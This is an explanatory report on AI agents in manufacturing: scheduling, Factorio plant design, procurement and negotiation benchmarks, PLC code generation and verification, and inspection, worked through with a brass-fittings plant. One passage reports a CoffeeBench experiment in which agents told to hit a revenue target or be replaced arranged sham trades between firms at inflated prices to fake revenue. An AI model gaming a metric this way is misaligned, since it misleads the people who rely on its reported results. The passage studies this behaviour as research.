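If the lathe takes the orders in the sequence A, B, C and the mill takes them in the sequence C, A, B, all three are finished after 7 hours. No schedule can be shorter, because each machine has 7 hours of work. If the lathe instead runs B, A, C and the mill runs C, B, A, the same work takes 9 hours, because the mill twice waits an hour for a part. Three orders are easy to schedule on paper. With 10 orders that each visit five machines, there are (10!)⁵, or about 6 × 10³², possible combinations of sequences, which is too many to try them all.

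A language model can read the orders and propose a schedule directly. It can easily take informal information into account, such as a customer who doesn't mind waiting until Thursday, but there is no guarantee that the schedule is close to the best one. The model can also write the problem down for an optimizer, a program that searches for the best solution under stated rules. For example, the rules might say that job A must start on the mill at least 2 hours after it starts on the lathe, and that the lathe must finish one of jobs A and B before starting the other. An optimizer can often prove that its schedule is the best possible under the rules it was given. But if the model omits the fact that one operator has to set up both machines, the schedule may require that operator to be in two places at once.

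The welding workshop is an example of the second approach, though it involved designing a plant, not scheduling its daily work. Opus chose which quantities to vary and what to aim for, then ran SimuLean's genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates. The search found a design that was almost as fast with 20 assembly beds and workers instead of 24. That run used the description with the crane error, so the saving may not hold, but the division of labour between Opus and the algorithm worked. In job-shop scheduling, a system by Wang also leaves the search to conventional software. *AssemPlanner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wang's agents interpret the problem and select a suitable scheduling algorithm.

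AssemPlanner balances the line directly. One of its agents divides the assembly steps among the stations, reviews the result and tries again. Zhang and colleagues report that this performs about as well as established methods, including reinforcement learning and two search algorithms modelled on the behaviour of bees and butterflies. Its advantage is that it takes less preparation. A user can adapt the agent to a new product by changing its written instructions, whereas the older methods need an expert to tune them. A plant that already has a well-tuned scheduling program would gain much less.

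### From a request to an assembly plan

AssemPlanner turns a request such as "Assemble one valve" into a list of steps for robots, with the parts and tools for each. A central agent works out what information is missing and where to get it. It gets the assembly procedure and step times from a second agent, which looks them up in a database of linked facts. A line-balancing agent then assigns the steps to stations, and a structured map shows which shelves and resources are available. If the line can't meet the required cycle time, the central agent revises the plan and tries again.

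Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual agents and of complete plans separately. The agent that looks up facts correctly answered all the questions that needed a single fact and 98.8% of those that needed several. The central agent broke tasks into subtasks with over 96% accuracy. But accuracy on complete plans was only a little over 68%, even with two worked examples in the prompt.

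Small errors add up, as they do with the corrections at the lathe. Nine independent steps, each done correctly 96% of the time, would give a fully correct plan only 69% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on a physical line that assembles pressure valves, and report that it made the line much quicker to set up. But they warn that a planning error can wreck equipment or halt production. At a 68% success rate, someone would have to check every plan before the robots moved.

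### Building a factory in a game

In the computer game Factorio, a player mines ore, places machines and connects them with conveyor belts until the factory can build a rocket. Unlike the simulation tasks, the game makes the player decide where everything goes. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns the game into a test for AI agents. The agent writes short Python programs that place and inspect machines, then reads the output and any error messages. In "lab-play", it receives all the machines it needs and has to build a production line for one product, typically at 16 items a minute. In "open-play", it starts on an enormous map and has to build the largest factory it can.

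The first results, from March 2025, were poor. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 7 of the 24 lab-play tasks and succeeded in 21.9% of its attempts. Even the strongest models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when a product had more than three ingredients. They put machines too close together to leave room for belts. When output was too low, they often checked whether each machine was working but not whether the machines were connected correctly. GPT-4o once made the same mistake 78 times in a row and got the same error message each time.

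By September 2025, models had for the first time completed some tasks in the harder half of the Factorio Learning Environment, according to the project's own page. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, ahead of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Many of the successful factories weren't fully automatic because the agents carried materials themselves or filled storage chests in advance. The test leaves each factory alone for 60 seconds before checking its output, but a full chest can keep a line running for longer than that, hiding a missing connection that an hour-long test would probably expose.

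Those models are now more than a year old. In October 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio* (Madden, 2026) described a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol launched the rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, with the game's hostile creatures switched off. The model played through a Python library that gave it the same reach and limited view of the map as a human player. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had failed to use conveyor belts at all. Hopkins and colleagues estimate that a launch takes about 10 million units of raw material, so this factory was far beyond anything in the 2025 results. The run shows that a current model can take a factory from bare ground to a very complicated final product. As a single run with a different interface, it can't be compared with the lab-play percentages or show how often Sol would succeed.

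Late in the game, Sol failed to connect some parts of the factory and repeatedly carried supplies between them by hand. Madden had expected problems of scale to appear earlier. Moving parts by hand matters less in a small plant than in a large one. An operator who carries fittings from the lathe to the washing tank in trays of 50 makes the trip only once every 46 minutes. In a plant that makes thousands of parts an hour, the same workaround would need a crew, whose wages would add to the cost of every part.

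The game Factorio reproduces many of the difficulties of plant design. A shortage of one part slows down everything that uses it, and each expansion needs more power, space and raw material. Kant (2025) argues in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* that this makes it a better test of engineering than a set of fixed questions. Kant answers the objection that such games leave out detailed physics and regulation by arguing that the omission makes it easier to see how well an agent plans, and that more specialized tests can cover the rest.

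That is a fair defence of the game as a test of planning, but the game omits much of what would decide whether the fittings plant meets its target. In the standard game, a machine with enough power and material takes the same time over every item, never wears out and never produces scrap. The split fittings line has only 22 minutes a day to spare, and a dull threading tool or a late delivery of brass could use them up in a morning. Kant suggests adding supply shortages and power failures to the game, which would at least test whether an agent can repair a plan after something goes wrong.

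## Buying materials and equipment

Someone has to order the right brass bar early enough, from a reliable supplier, and at a price that leaves a profit on each fitting. If the brass arrives late, both lathes stop, however well the engineer laid out the plant.

The buyer starts with a specification. An order for 18 mm brass bar has to name the alloy, because some brass alloys are much easier to machine than others and some contain too much lead for use with drinking water. It also has to state the bar's length and how far its diameter may vary. Next the buyer finds suppliers and asks for quotations, which are usually hard to compare. One supplier may quote per kilogram including delivery, and another per bar without it. The buyer and supplier then negotiate the price, the delivery date and the time allowed for payment. After placing the order, the buyer tracks it and checks what arrives. If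 the supplier sends 180 bars instead of 200, or the wrong alloy, the buyer has to decide whether to keep them, return them or ask for a discount, and the supplier may not agree.

The plant buys brass every month, so the buyer can spot a mistake within weeks and correct the next order, but a lathe is a one-off purchase. Suppose an agent compares lathes on price, speed and accuracy but overlooks the bore of the spindle, the hole that the bar passes through. If the bore only accepts bars up to 16 mm, the plant's 18 mm bar won't fit, and nobody may notice until the mechanics install the machine, months after the order, when the plant has already paid most of the price. The buyer could guard against this by having the manufacturer cut a batch of real fittings before shipping the lathe.

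### When to order more brass

If each bar yields 50 fittings, the plant uses an average of 10 bars a day. Scrap and stoppages make the daily figure vary, with a standard deviation of, say, 2 bars. The supplier takes 10 working days to deliver. The plant should place an order when its stock, including bars already on order, falls to

reorder point = d × L + z × σ × √L

where d is the average daily use, L the delivery time in days and σ the standard deviation of daily use. The factor z depends on how much risk the owner accepts. For a 95% chance of not running out before the delivery arrives, it is 1.645. The first term is the 100 bars that the plant expects to use while it waits. The second is the safety stock, 1.645 × 2 × √10, or about 10 bars. Rounded up, the reorder point is 111 bars. A plant that orders once a month would then run out about once every 20 months.

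This assumes that every delivery takes exactly 10 days. If the delivery time has a standard deviation of 2 days, the safety stock becomes 1.645 × √(10 × 2² + 10² × 2²), or about 35 bars, and the reorder point rises to 135. An unreliable supplier therefore increases the safety stock much more here than uneven use at the lathes does.

A spreadsheet can do this calculation, so a correct answer is little evidence of a model's ability. Getting the inputs is harder. The agent has to work out daily use from stock records, which will be wrong if an operator took bars without recording it. It has to estimate how long deliveries take, which may differ from what the supplier promises, and a new supplier has no delivery history to check. It also has to find out what a day's stoppage would cost, because that determines whether a 5% risk is acceptable.

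### Bargaining over one contract

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested how well nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain once they have all the facts they need. All nine models now have successors. In the game, a seller can make a product for $30 a unit and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and can add messages to persuade each other. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, neither earns anything.

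Demand varies around its average, so the buyer will probably be left with some unsold units. When the average is 80, the best order is 80 units, of which the buyer can expect to sell about 76. The deal creates a surplus of 60 × 76 − 30 × 80, or $2,160, and a payment of $3,480 would divide it equally. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, since the seller would then settle for less. Perfectly rational players would still agree after 1.25 rounds on average, because the offers soon reveal whether the buyer's demand is high or low.

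In 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the available surplus, but took 2.98 rounds on average. The game discounts profit for each round of delay, and after that discount the agents kept only 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% for ideal players. Liang and Xu treat this discounted measure as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes seconds. With a salesperson who replies once a day, the extra rounds would delay the purchase by about two days.

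Weaker models also made the more serious mistake of accepting deals that would lose money, although every agent was instructed to reject them. At least one side did this in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. A few lines of code in the harness could check the profit before any agreement takes effect.

The agents' shares of the surplus depended partly on which company had made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the strongest models from different companies met, Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as the buyer and 48% as the seller, while Qwen3-Max got 27% as the seller. So if the supplier also uses an agent, the price of brass may depend on which two models are bargaining.

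Models also failed to make full use of a strong bargaining position. Both sides in the game know how much each loses by waiting, and in theory a patient buyer facing an impatient seller should get 91% of the surplus. The agents in that position got 71%. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, they got 40%, compared with 13% in theory. A plant that could easily wait for its brass might therefore overpay.

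The game leaves out most of a buyer's research. Both sides know the seller's production cost, which a brass supplier would be unlikely to reveal, and the buyer has no other supplier.

### A year with the same suppliers

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn from repeated dealings. It gave 18 models ¥100,000 each and a simulated year to run up to four online stores. The agents had to research the market, buy stock from any of 576 suppliers, set prices, ship orders and avoid running out of cash. Each model went through the year five times.

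Every supplier has a hidden floor, the lowest price it will accept. Fixed rules determine its prices and concessions, and a language model only puts them into words. Without those rules, an eloquent agent could talk a supplier below its floor and raise its score through manipulation. In one example, a supplier with a floor of ¥101.27 quotes ¥149.81 for an item that the agent can resell for about ¥199.75. The bargaining score is the resale price minus the price paid, divided by the resale price minus the floor, so accepting this first quote scores about 0.5. The best bargainer, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.81, equivalent to paying about ¥120 for this item. The weakest, Kimi K2.6, averaged 0.60, or about ¥141.

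The agents did worse at learning from past purchases. Their records include 8,647 repeat purchases of an item from the same honest supplier. Since a supplier's price floor stays the same, an agent can sensibly aim for the lowest price it has already obtained. Fan and colleagues measured how far later prices exceeded that best price, then divided the result by what they got after shuffling each agent's prices into a random order. A ratio below 1 means the agent improved over time. The median was 1.37, and 16 of the 18 models showed no clear improvement in bargaining over the year.

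The two exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 0.83, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.92. Only Qwen's result is clearly better than chance. Alibaba's Qwen team led the benchmark's development, so outside researchers should check its model's result, which they can do with the published code.

Forgetting may explain some of the failures. The harness deletes the oldest part of a conversation that gets too long, and although agents can save up to 20 notes, they used only 2.1% of their tool calls for them. Fan and colleagues could not establish whether forgetting was the cause. If it was, a harness that displayed every past price before a negotiation could help a lot. A brass buyer would also have to allow for changes in the price of copper, brass's main ingredient.

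About a quarter of the suppliers are dishonest. Some inflate their prices, while others ship too little or send defective goods. Claude Opus 4.7 spent only 0.1% of its purchasing budget with them, compared with 20% for Qwen3.5-Plus. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 18% with them and still finished the year with the most money, an average of ¥1.43 million, so an agent can buy carelessly and still make a good profit. Agents also went back to suppliers who had cheated them. Of the 1,141 deals with dishonest suppliers, 943 were for an item that the agent agreed to buy from the same supplier at least twice. In the simulation, defective goods get mixed with the rest of the stock, so their source is hard to identify. The fittings plant could avoid this by counting and measuring each delivery and storing each supplier's bars separately.

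Buying too much stock too early can bankrupt a business even when its suppliers are honest. The stores pay for stock immediately but don't receive customers' money until at least nine days after shipping. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, including two on day 17, before any revenue had arrived.

### The cheapest supplier and the best one

Cheaper goods may also be of poorer quality. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running a simulated supermarket a choice of five suppliers for each of 96 products. The agents could see prices but had to infer quality from returns and customer reviews. They chose the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the one with the best quality 21.5% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from picking at random.

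Buying from the supplier with the best materials isn't always the most profitable choice, but the cheapest supplier can easily be the wrong one. If a $40 brass bar yields 50 good fittings, the brass costs 80 cents per fitting. A $38 bar with flaws that spoil four of the 50 costs almost 83 cents per good fitting, not counting the wasted lathe time.

Zhang and colleagues compared seven models with an oracle, a set of hand-written rules with access to information hidden from the models. After 180 days the oracle had a net worth of 131,510. The best model, GPT-5.5, had 24,351, less than the 30,000 it started with, and only one other model stayed in business for the full period. The oracle's extra information makes it an unfair standard for any human or agent, but the models' results are from their best runs, so their usual results were presumably worse.

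The agents also neglected many of the store's products. Under the better agents, the store sold over 30 different products on a typical day, but no model examined or acted on more than eight of them a day on average. The fittings plant has fewer things to buy, but running out of cutting fluid would stop the lathes, just as running out of brass would.

### Buying from other agents

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) tests newer models in a simulated supply chain of two coffee farms, two roasters and two shops. The model under test runs one roaster for 90 days, starting with $7,000. It has to buy green beans, roast them and sell them before they spoil. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. One farm is reliable, while the other has lower costs but often delivers late or delivers less than was ordered. The agents have to discover this for themselves. The table gives averages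 over three runs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold.

| Who runs the roaster | Net income | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% |
| A program with fixed rules | $3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% |
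| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

The program's income varied so much between runs that its middle ranking is unreliable. The top two models have a much clearer lead. Both sold at high prices, but only Sonnet also bought cheaply. Its offers averaged 15% below the farms' asking prices, compared with 2% to 9% for the other models. The farms rejected more of its offers but gradually lowered their prices, and Sonnet eventually paid about $4 per kilogram, while the others paid $5 to $7.

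Sugiura and colleagues point out that most of this gain came at the farms' expense, because the farms had only two roasters to sell to. A plant that buys 200 bars a month from a large metal dealer is in a much weaker bargaining position, and if it keeps making low offers, the dealer might stop replying.

In a separate 30-day experiment, Sugiura and colleagues tested whether agents would inflate their figures. They told the agent running each roaster to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced, and added that nothing else counted and that the method was up to the agent. GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram. Each would record $30,000 in revenue without any real gain. The firms made such trades in all three runs when another copy of Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro ran the rival roaster, and in two runs when Gemini 3.8 Flash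 did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused.

The instructions encouraged this behaviour, and agents that only had to maximize their income never tried it. Adding one sentence that warned of an audit or prohibited fraud also stopped the inflated trades, but the agents then sold below cost to reach the target. A plant owner could create a similar problem by judging a buying agent on its discounts from the list price. The agent could score well by choosing suppliers with inflated list prices, so the cost of brass per good fitting would be a better measure.

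### What simulated suppliers leave out

All these tests define the goods in advance, so an agent may pay too much for coffee beans, but it can't order the wrong alloy or leave out the diameter. The closest thing to buying a lathe is a one-time capacity upgrade available to the roasters in *CoffeeBench*. The agent has to decide whether the extra output is worth the price, but it doesn't have to compare different upgrades or check that the one it buys will fit.

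Simulated suppliers are also easier to deal with than real ones. A real metal dealer may ignore an unknown customer, demand payment in advance or insist on a minimum order of a tonne. If a delivery is wrong, the dealer may blame the carrier or claim that the plant damaged the metal. The buyer then needs photographs, measurements and the terms of the contract, and has to judge whether winning the argument is worth losing the supplier. In *CoffeeBench*, a buyer can return goods within 14 days if they are fresh enough.

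### Automated buying at real companies

Some large companies already let software negotiate with real suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had standard contracts that often went unnegotiated. Hiring more buyers to negotiate these contracts would have cost more than it gained, so Walmart used a chatbot made by Pactum. The chatbot reached agreements with 68% of the suppliers it approached, according to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023).

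The chatbot had much less freedom than the agents in the simulations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which draws on a three-year study of dozens of organizations, explains that people first choose the suppliers and set the acceptable trade-offs, such as a lower price in return for earlier payment. The chatbot then offers these trade-offs to a person at the supplier. Its success is therefore evidence that automated negotiation can work within fixed limits, but not that a general-purpose model can set those limits.

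Estimates of the savings vary. One of Pactum's founders told Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability per deal. ASCM, an association for supply-chain professionals, cites average savings of 3%, while MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7% to 10%. All these numbers appear to come from Walmart or Pactum, and none comes from a controlled trial. Nobody had negotiated many of the contracts before, so the savings show that the chatbot does better than no negotiation, but not whether it bargains better than a human buyer.

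More recent claims have the same weakness. Vertice (2026) announced in September that its agent had saved customers an average of 18% in over 4,000 software negotiations. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so sellers can afford large discounts that a brass dealer can't. Pactum reports more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell, with a 10% improvement in payment terms. General-purpose models have also ordered stock for AI-run shops and cafés, though buying is only one part of those experiments.

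Companies differ in how much they let the software decide. At the shipping company Maersk, a person approves the final agreement, according to MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. Walmart lets AI settle terms without human approval when restocking frequently purchased, low-margin goods. Reordering brass is similar, because each purchase is small and a mistake can be corrected in the next order. But the savings figures may not reflect the effect on supplier relationships, which Walmart and Maersk had difficulty maintaining during their trials, according to a case study by the Thunderbird School of Global Management.

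A small plant can't promise suppliers the growth that Walmart can, but it may be able to make them compete. The Scottish biscuit maker Walker's Shortbread has only five full-time buyers, and in the first half of 2023 it used automated negotiations for 90% of its spending on raw ingredients. MIT Sloan Management Review reports savings of 1.5% to 7%, mainly from online auctions in which approved suppliers bid against each other. These auctions don't need a language model. Before an auction, the buyers find new suppliers, request quotations and check that each bidder can deliver.

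## Programming the machines' controllers

Once the equipment is in place, someone has to program the PLC that runs the conveyor, washing tank and guard doors. A PLC repeats a cycle, called a scan, for as long as it has power. In each scan, it reads all its inputs, such as switches and position sensors, runs its program from top to bottom using those values, then sets all its outputs, such as motors and valves. A machine's PLC may scan every 10 milliseconds, while controllers in large process plants typically scan every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, as Koziolek, Braun and colleagues explain in *Spec2Control* (2025).

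This repetition makes PLC programs different from office software. The program carries some values over from one scan to the next, so an error can appear for a fraction of a second and vanish. Timing matters because the program keeps running while a valve or motor responds. Mistakes can also do more harm than in office software, because a conveyor that starts at the wrong moment can crush a hand. Programmers therefore add interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. Plants usually also put emergency stops and guard doors on a separate safety circuit, so that an ordinary programming error can't disable them.

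Most PLC languages follow a common standard, but each manufacturer has its own dialect. Researchers usually ask language models to write *Structured Text*, the language that most resembles ordinary programming. *AutoPLC* (2024) reported that only 27% of Claude 3.5's programs compiled (could be translated for the controller) in Siemens's software, compared with 58% in CODESYS, a competing system. The AutoPLC system, which uses a database of the manufacturers' documentation and examples, got over 90% to compile in both, at an average cost of 13 cents per task.

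### A clamp and a spindle

Suppose the plant fits an air-powered clamp to one of its lathes, to hold each fitting while the lathe threads the second end. The PLC has to close the clamp before it starts the spindle. A first attempt might look like this:

```
every scan:
    if start_button:
        close_clamp = ON
    spindle = (close_clamp has been ON for 0.5 seconds)
```

The clamp normally closes in 0.3 seconds, so the program works in a trial run. One morning the air pressure is low and the clamp takes 0.8 seconds. The spindle starts with the fitting still loose and may throw it across the machine. The program gave its commands in the right order, but it never checked that the clamp had closed. The repair is to add a sensor and change the last line:

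```
    spindle = close_clamp and clamp_closed
```

Here `clamp_closed` is the signal from the sensor. The spindle now waits until the clamp is closed, and it stops if the clamp opens. A real program would also have to handle the door, the stop button and what happens after a fault. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in a program for a gripper and a lift. The program waits a fixed time for the gripper to close, and if the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the part.

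### Generate, compile, verify, repair

General-purpose models wrote PLC code badly at first, so researchers paired them with conventional checking tools. In *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), the model drafted a design and then a program. A grammar checker, a compiler and a verification tool looked for errors, which the model then tried to fix, and an engineer could step in. This process raised the success rate from 47% to 72% and experts' rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

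Later that year, *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) automated the loop with separate agents for jobs such as planning, coding and debugging. On a set of 23 small tasks, GPT-4o produced verifiable code for 68% of the easy ones and 42.3% of the medium ones, according to a summary in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026). Agents4PLC also made the verification more useful by checking the program itself. In LLM4PLC, the tool checked a description of the design that the language model had written, so the final program could still depart from a correct design.

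### What a proof covers

*ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) defines formal verification as a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification in every possible execution. For the clamp, the specification might include the property "whenever `spindle` is on, `clamp_closed` is on". Testing can't establish this for a sizeable program, because even ten on-off inputs have 1,024 combinations in one scan and over a million in two. A model checker translates the program into a set of states and searches for a reachable state that breaks the property. In the first clamp program, it would find one in which half a second has passed and the sensor is still off. It would also return the sequence of inputs that leads there, so the programmer can see what to repair.

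The proof is reliable only if it models the controller accurately. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) points out that none of the earlier verifiers it reviews accounts for the size of the numbers the controller can store or the range of values a physical input can have. Suppose the PLC counts finished fittings in a 16-bit number, which can't go above 32,767. At 500 fittings a day, the count would overflow on the 66th working day, in the plant's fourth month. A verifier that assumed the controller could store larger numbers would miss the overflow and approve the program.

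The tools also can't handle some programs. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a model checker on 32 programs with timers, and it reached no conclusion on any of their 174 properties. The first clamp program contains a timer, so this checker would probably have missed the bug.

If the same model writes both the program and the properties used to check the program, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Kim and colleagues found an example when they ran Agents4PLC with GPT-5.5. A gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor signaled when the receiver had the part. The model took this signal to mean that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for the part to arrive before releasing it, and the gripper never opened. The program passed its checks because the properties contained the same mistake.

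### From a written description to a control diagram

Koziolek and colleagues work for ABB, which sells control systems for refineries, power stations and other large plants. Engineers there usually program a controller by connecting ready-made blocks, such as a level sensor or a valve, in a diagram. Their system, Spec2Control, produces this diagram from the customer's written description of the plant. GPT-5 selects the blocks, connects them and sets the alarm levels, and conventional software draws the result.

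The researchers tested it on descriptions of ten plants, including a paper mill and a steelworks, with 65 sections in total. Customers' documents are confidential, so a language model generated these descriptions from textbooks and diagrams, and ABB engineers reviewed them. GPT-5 chose the right control strategy in every section. It made 98.6% of the strategy's connections correctly and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly, at a cost of about 63 cents per section.

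These scores don't account for much of what could go wrong. The comparison left out timers and on-off conditions outside the main control strategy, because engineers can write them in many valid ways. Nobody ran the diagrams against a simulated plant, and the system doesn't yet handle start-up and shutdown sequences. The clamp program consists almost entirely of timing, conditions and sequence, so the 98.6% score is weak evidence that the system could handle the fittings plant.

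The reported saving of 94% to 96% of engineers' time needs a similar correction. It compares about 5 minutes of fixing errors with an estimated 86 to 128 minutes of building a diagram by hand. With or without the tool, an engineer must also check that the diagram does what the customer wants, which takes an estimated 43 minutes per section. Including this review on both sides reduces the saving to between 63% and 72%, which is still large, but most of the remaining work is human judgement. ABB also tried the tool on commercial projects, including a desalination plant, and found that it needed to interview experienced engineers to learn how they use each library of blocks.

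### Fitting new code into an existing project

A new program usually has to work with existing code. Tu and colleagues at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA designed the SemaPLC agent to write such programs. It receives the request and the current project, and looks up the names and blocks it should reuse. It reviews its code against a checklist, compiles it with the rest of the project and runs it with chosen inputs. If the agent then changes even one line, the harness discards all earlier results and repeats the checks. The agent gets two repairs per check, and if the check still fails, the harness reports the task as incomplete.

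One set of tests contained 117 separate functions. On average, 72.6% of the programs written by seven models passed formal verification, compared with 55.3% when the same models worked without the tools and instructions. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 82.1%. But a program passed if the checker confirmed at least 80% of its properties. The tasks have about five properties each, so a program could typically pass while violating one, even the one that kept the spindle from starting.

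The other set consisted of programming projects made from the 65 plant sections in Spec2Control. On average, 89.4% of the programs compiled with the rest of the project. When Tu and colleagues ran them and compared their outputs with those of a correct program, the average score was only 52.2 out of 100, or 65.4 with GPT-5.5. The best earlier system scored 31.4. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, running the code during development raised the share of programs that compiled only slightly, from 83.1% to 84.6%, but raised the score for correct outputs from 43.7 to 54.1.

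In one refinery task, the program had to send a setting of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. SemaPLC's first draft of the program compiled but sent 2,500 in both cases. The agent found the error by simulating a low flow, then corrected the program.

### Checking every scan

A program can also give wrong outputs during a test and still end with the right one. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with correct ones after every scan, on 301 tasks. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly throughout. For models without extra tools, the success rate fell from 87% on tasks whose correct program had at most 20 lines to 49% on those with more than 80.

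In one task, four stored values move along a row one place at a time. A plant could use this to record which places on a conveyor hold a fitting. If all four are full and nothing new arrives, the first should become empty and the others should stay full. GPT-4o's program copied the values in the wrong order and marked all four as empty. A reset two scans later hid the error. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 programs that compiled but behaved wrongly.

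### Running the code against a simulated plant

To see what happens to the part, which comparing outputs still doesn't show, Kim and colleagues connected the generated programs to simulated grippers, lifts and conveyors. The movements of these devices determined the next sensor readings. The researchers wrote 100 tasks based on industrial projects and varied conditions such as device speed to make 473 cases. Each model had one attempt at each program and could not test it, and the researchers repeated this three times.

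GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. It broke safety rules in 65% of the hard cases that involved positioning machines and 32% of those that involved handling parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than GPT-5.5 on the easy cases but worse on the hard ones. Doubling the time limit fixed fewer than 2% of the cases that had missed their deadline or never finished, so slow programs were not the main problem.

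The fittings plant would involve the hard kind of task if one loading arm served both lathes. Even if each lathe's program were correct on its own, the arm could get stuck holding a finished fitting from one lathe while the other waited for the arm. Giving each lathe its own operator would avoid the problem, so a plant can make its control programs easier to write by choosing a simpler layout.

Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 inside adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC. Success ranged from 52.9% to 63.0%, and no system was clearly better than the model alone, which scored 61.1%. This seems to contradict Tu and colleagues' results, but weaker models gained most from SemaPLC, and many of those gains came from getting programs to compile, which GPT-5.5 seldom needs help with. SemaPLC's own tests also set the sensor values directly, so a test that switches `clamp_closed`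 on can't show that the clamp would never have closed.

An agent that could run its program in a simulated plant and watch the gripper might correct many of these faults. Siemens and Mitsubishi sell software for such simulations, but the models in the experiment had no access to a simulation. The experiment also didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers haven't checked their simulated devices against real ones.

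### Commissioning

Commissioning is the work of getting the installed machine to run as intended. Engineers usually start with the machine stopped and check that each sensor's signal reaches the right input. They then move one device at a time, run the whole sequence slowly without material, and finally make real parts. Many of the faults they find are outside the program.

If the clamp has separate sensors for open and closed and the electrician swaps their wires, the PLC receives the "closed" signal when the clamp is open. When the operator presses start, the spindle turns while the clamp is open and stops once the clamp grips. The proof about `spindle` and `clamp_closed` remains valid because it concerns only the signals inside the controller. A brass chip stuck to the "closed" sensor could cause a similar fault months later by keeping its signal on. An agent could find the swapped wires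 by asking an operator to open the clamp and checking which input changes, so the operator wouldn't have to diagnose the fault.

Mistakes in the specification are harder to find this way. Suppose it allows the clamp to open as soon as the PLC switches the spindle off. The spindle keeps turning for a few seconds, so a program that follows the specification will release a spinning fitting. Even short, published specifications contain errors. PLC engineers and later reviewers had to revise 53 of the 117 function tasks that SemaPLC took from Agents4PLC, because of problems including wrong constants, contradictions and unclear requirements.

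Few tests have used physical equipment. Fakih and colleagues tried LLM4PLC on a Fischertechnik model factory. Kersting and Benndorf, at the German research organization Fraunhofer, tested their agent on a machine that sorts metal discs by colour with light sensors and air-powered pushers. They gave the agent the list of inputs and outputs, the names used in the project and parts of the existing code. An engineer asked for a particular sequence of discs, had the resulting program compiled, and separately approved loading it onto the Mitsubishi controller. The machine then ran the new sequence.

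The demonstration shows that a model's code can run a real machine, but Kersting and Benndorf give no success rate. They also had to give the agent details missing from the lists, such as where the discs were stored, which way the belt moved and in what order the pushers stood. This help is acceptable for coverage, but integration would require the agent to recognize what it didn't know and ask someone to look.

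Companies already use these tools on customers' projects, though with engineers in charge. Tu and colleagues say that a typical custom project takes about one person-month of programming and debugging, and that their agents cut this work by an average of 45%, according to internal reports. The 45% figure does not come from a controlled comparison. One engineer described finishing all the PLC code for an urgent order in a day, but the team had not yet commissioned it at the customer's site, so nobody knew how much of it would work.

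## Inspecting parts and tracing defects

Once the machines run, an inspector has to measure the fittings and look for faults that measurements miss, such as cracks or scratches. When bad parts become more common, someone has to find out why. Instruments and simple formulas already do most of the measuring, so a general-purpose model would mainly operate them. It could replace more human work in checking photographs for faults and tracing the causes of defects.

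### Measuring a fitting

An operator can check the outside diameter with a micrometer and the threads with two ring gauges, one that must screw on fully and one that must jam after a turn or two. For shapes that are harder to measure, a coordinate-measuring machine touches the part at several points, and software fits a circle or a plane through them. *Focal Plate Prototyping for Modular Focal Planes of Stage-5 Instruments* (2026) gives one such machine's typical precision as ±2.4 micrometres, far finer than the fitting's tolerance of 50 micrometres.

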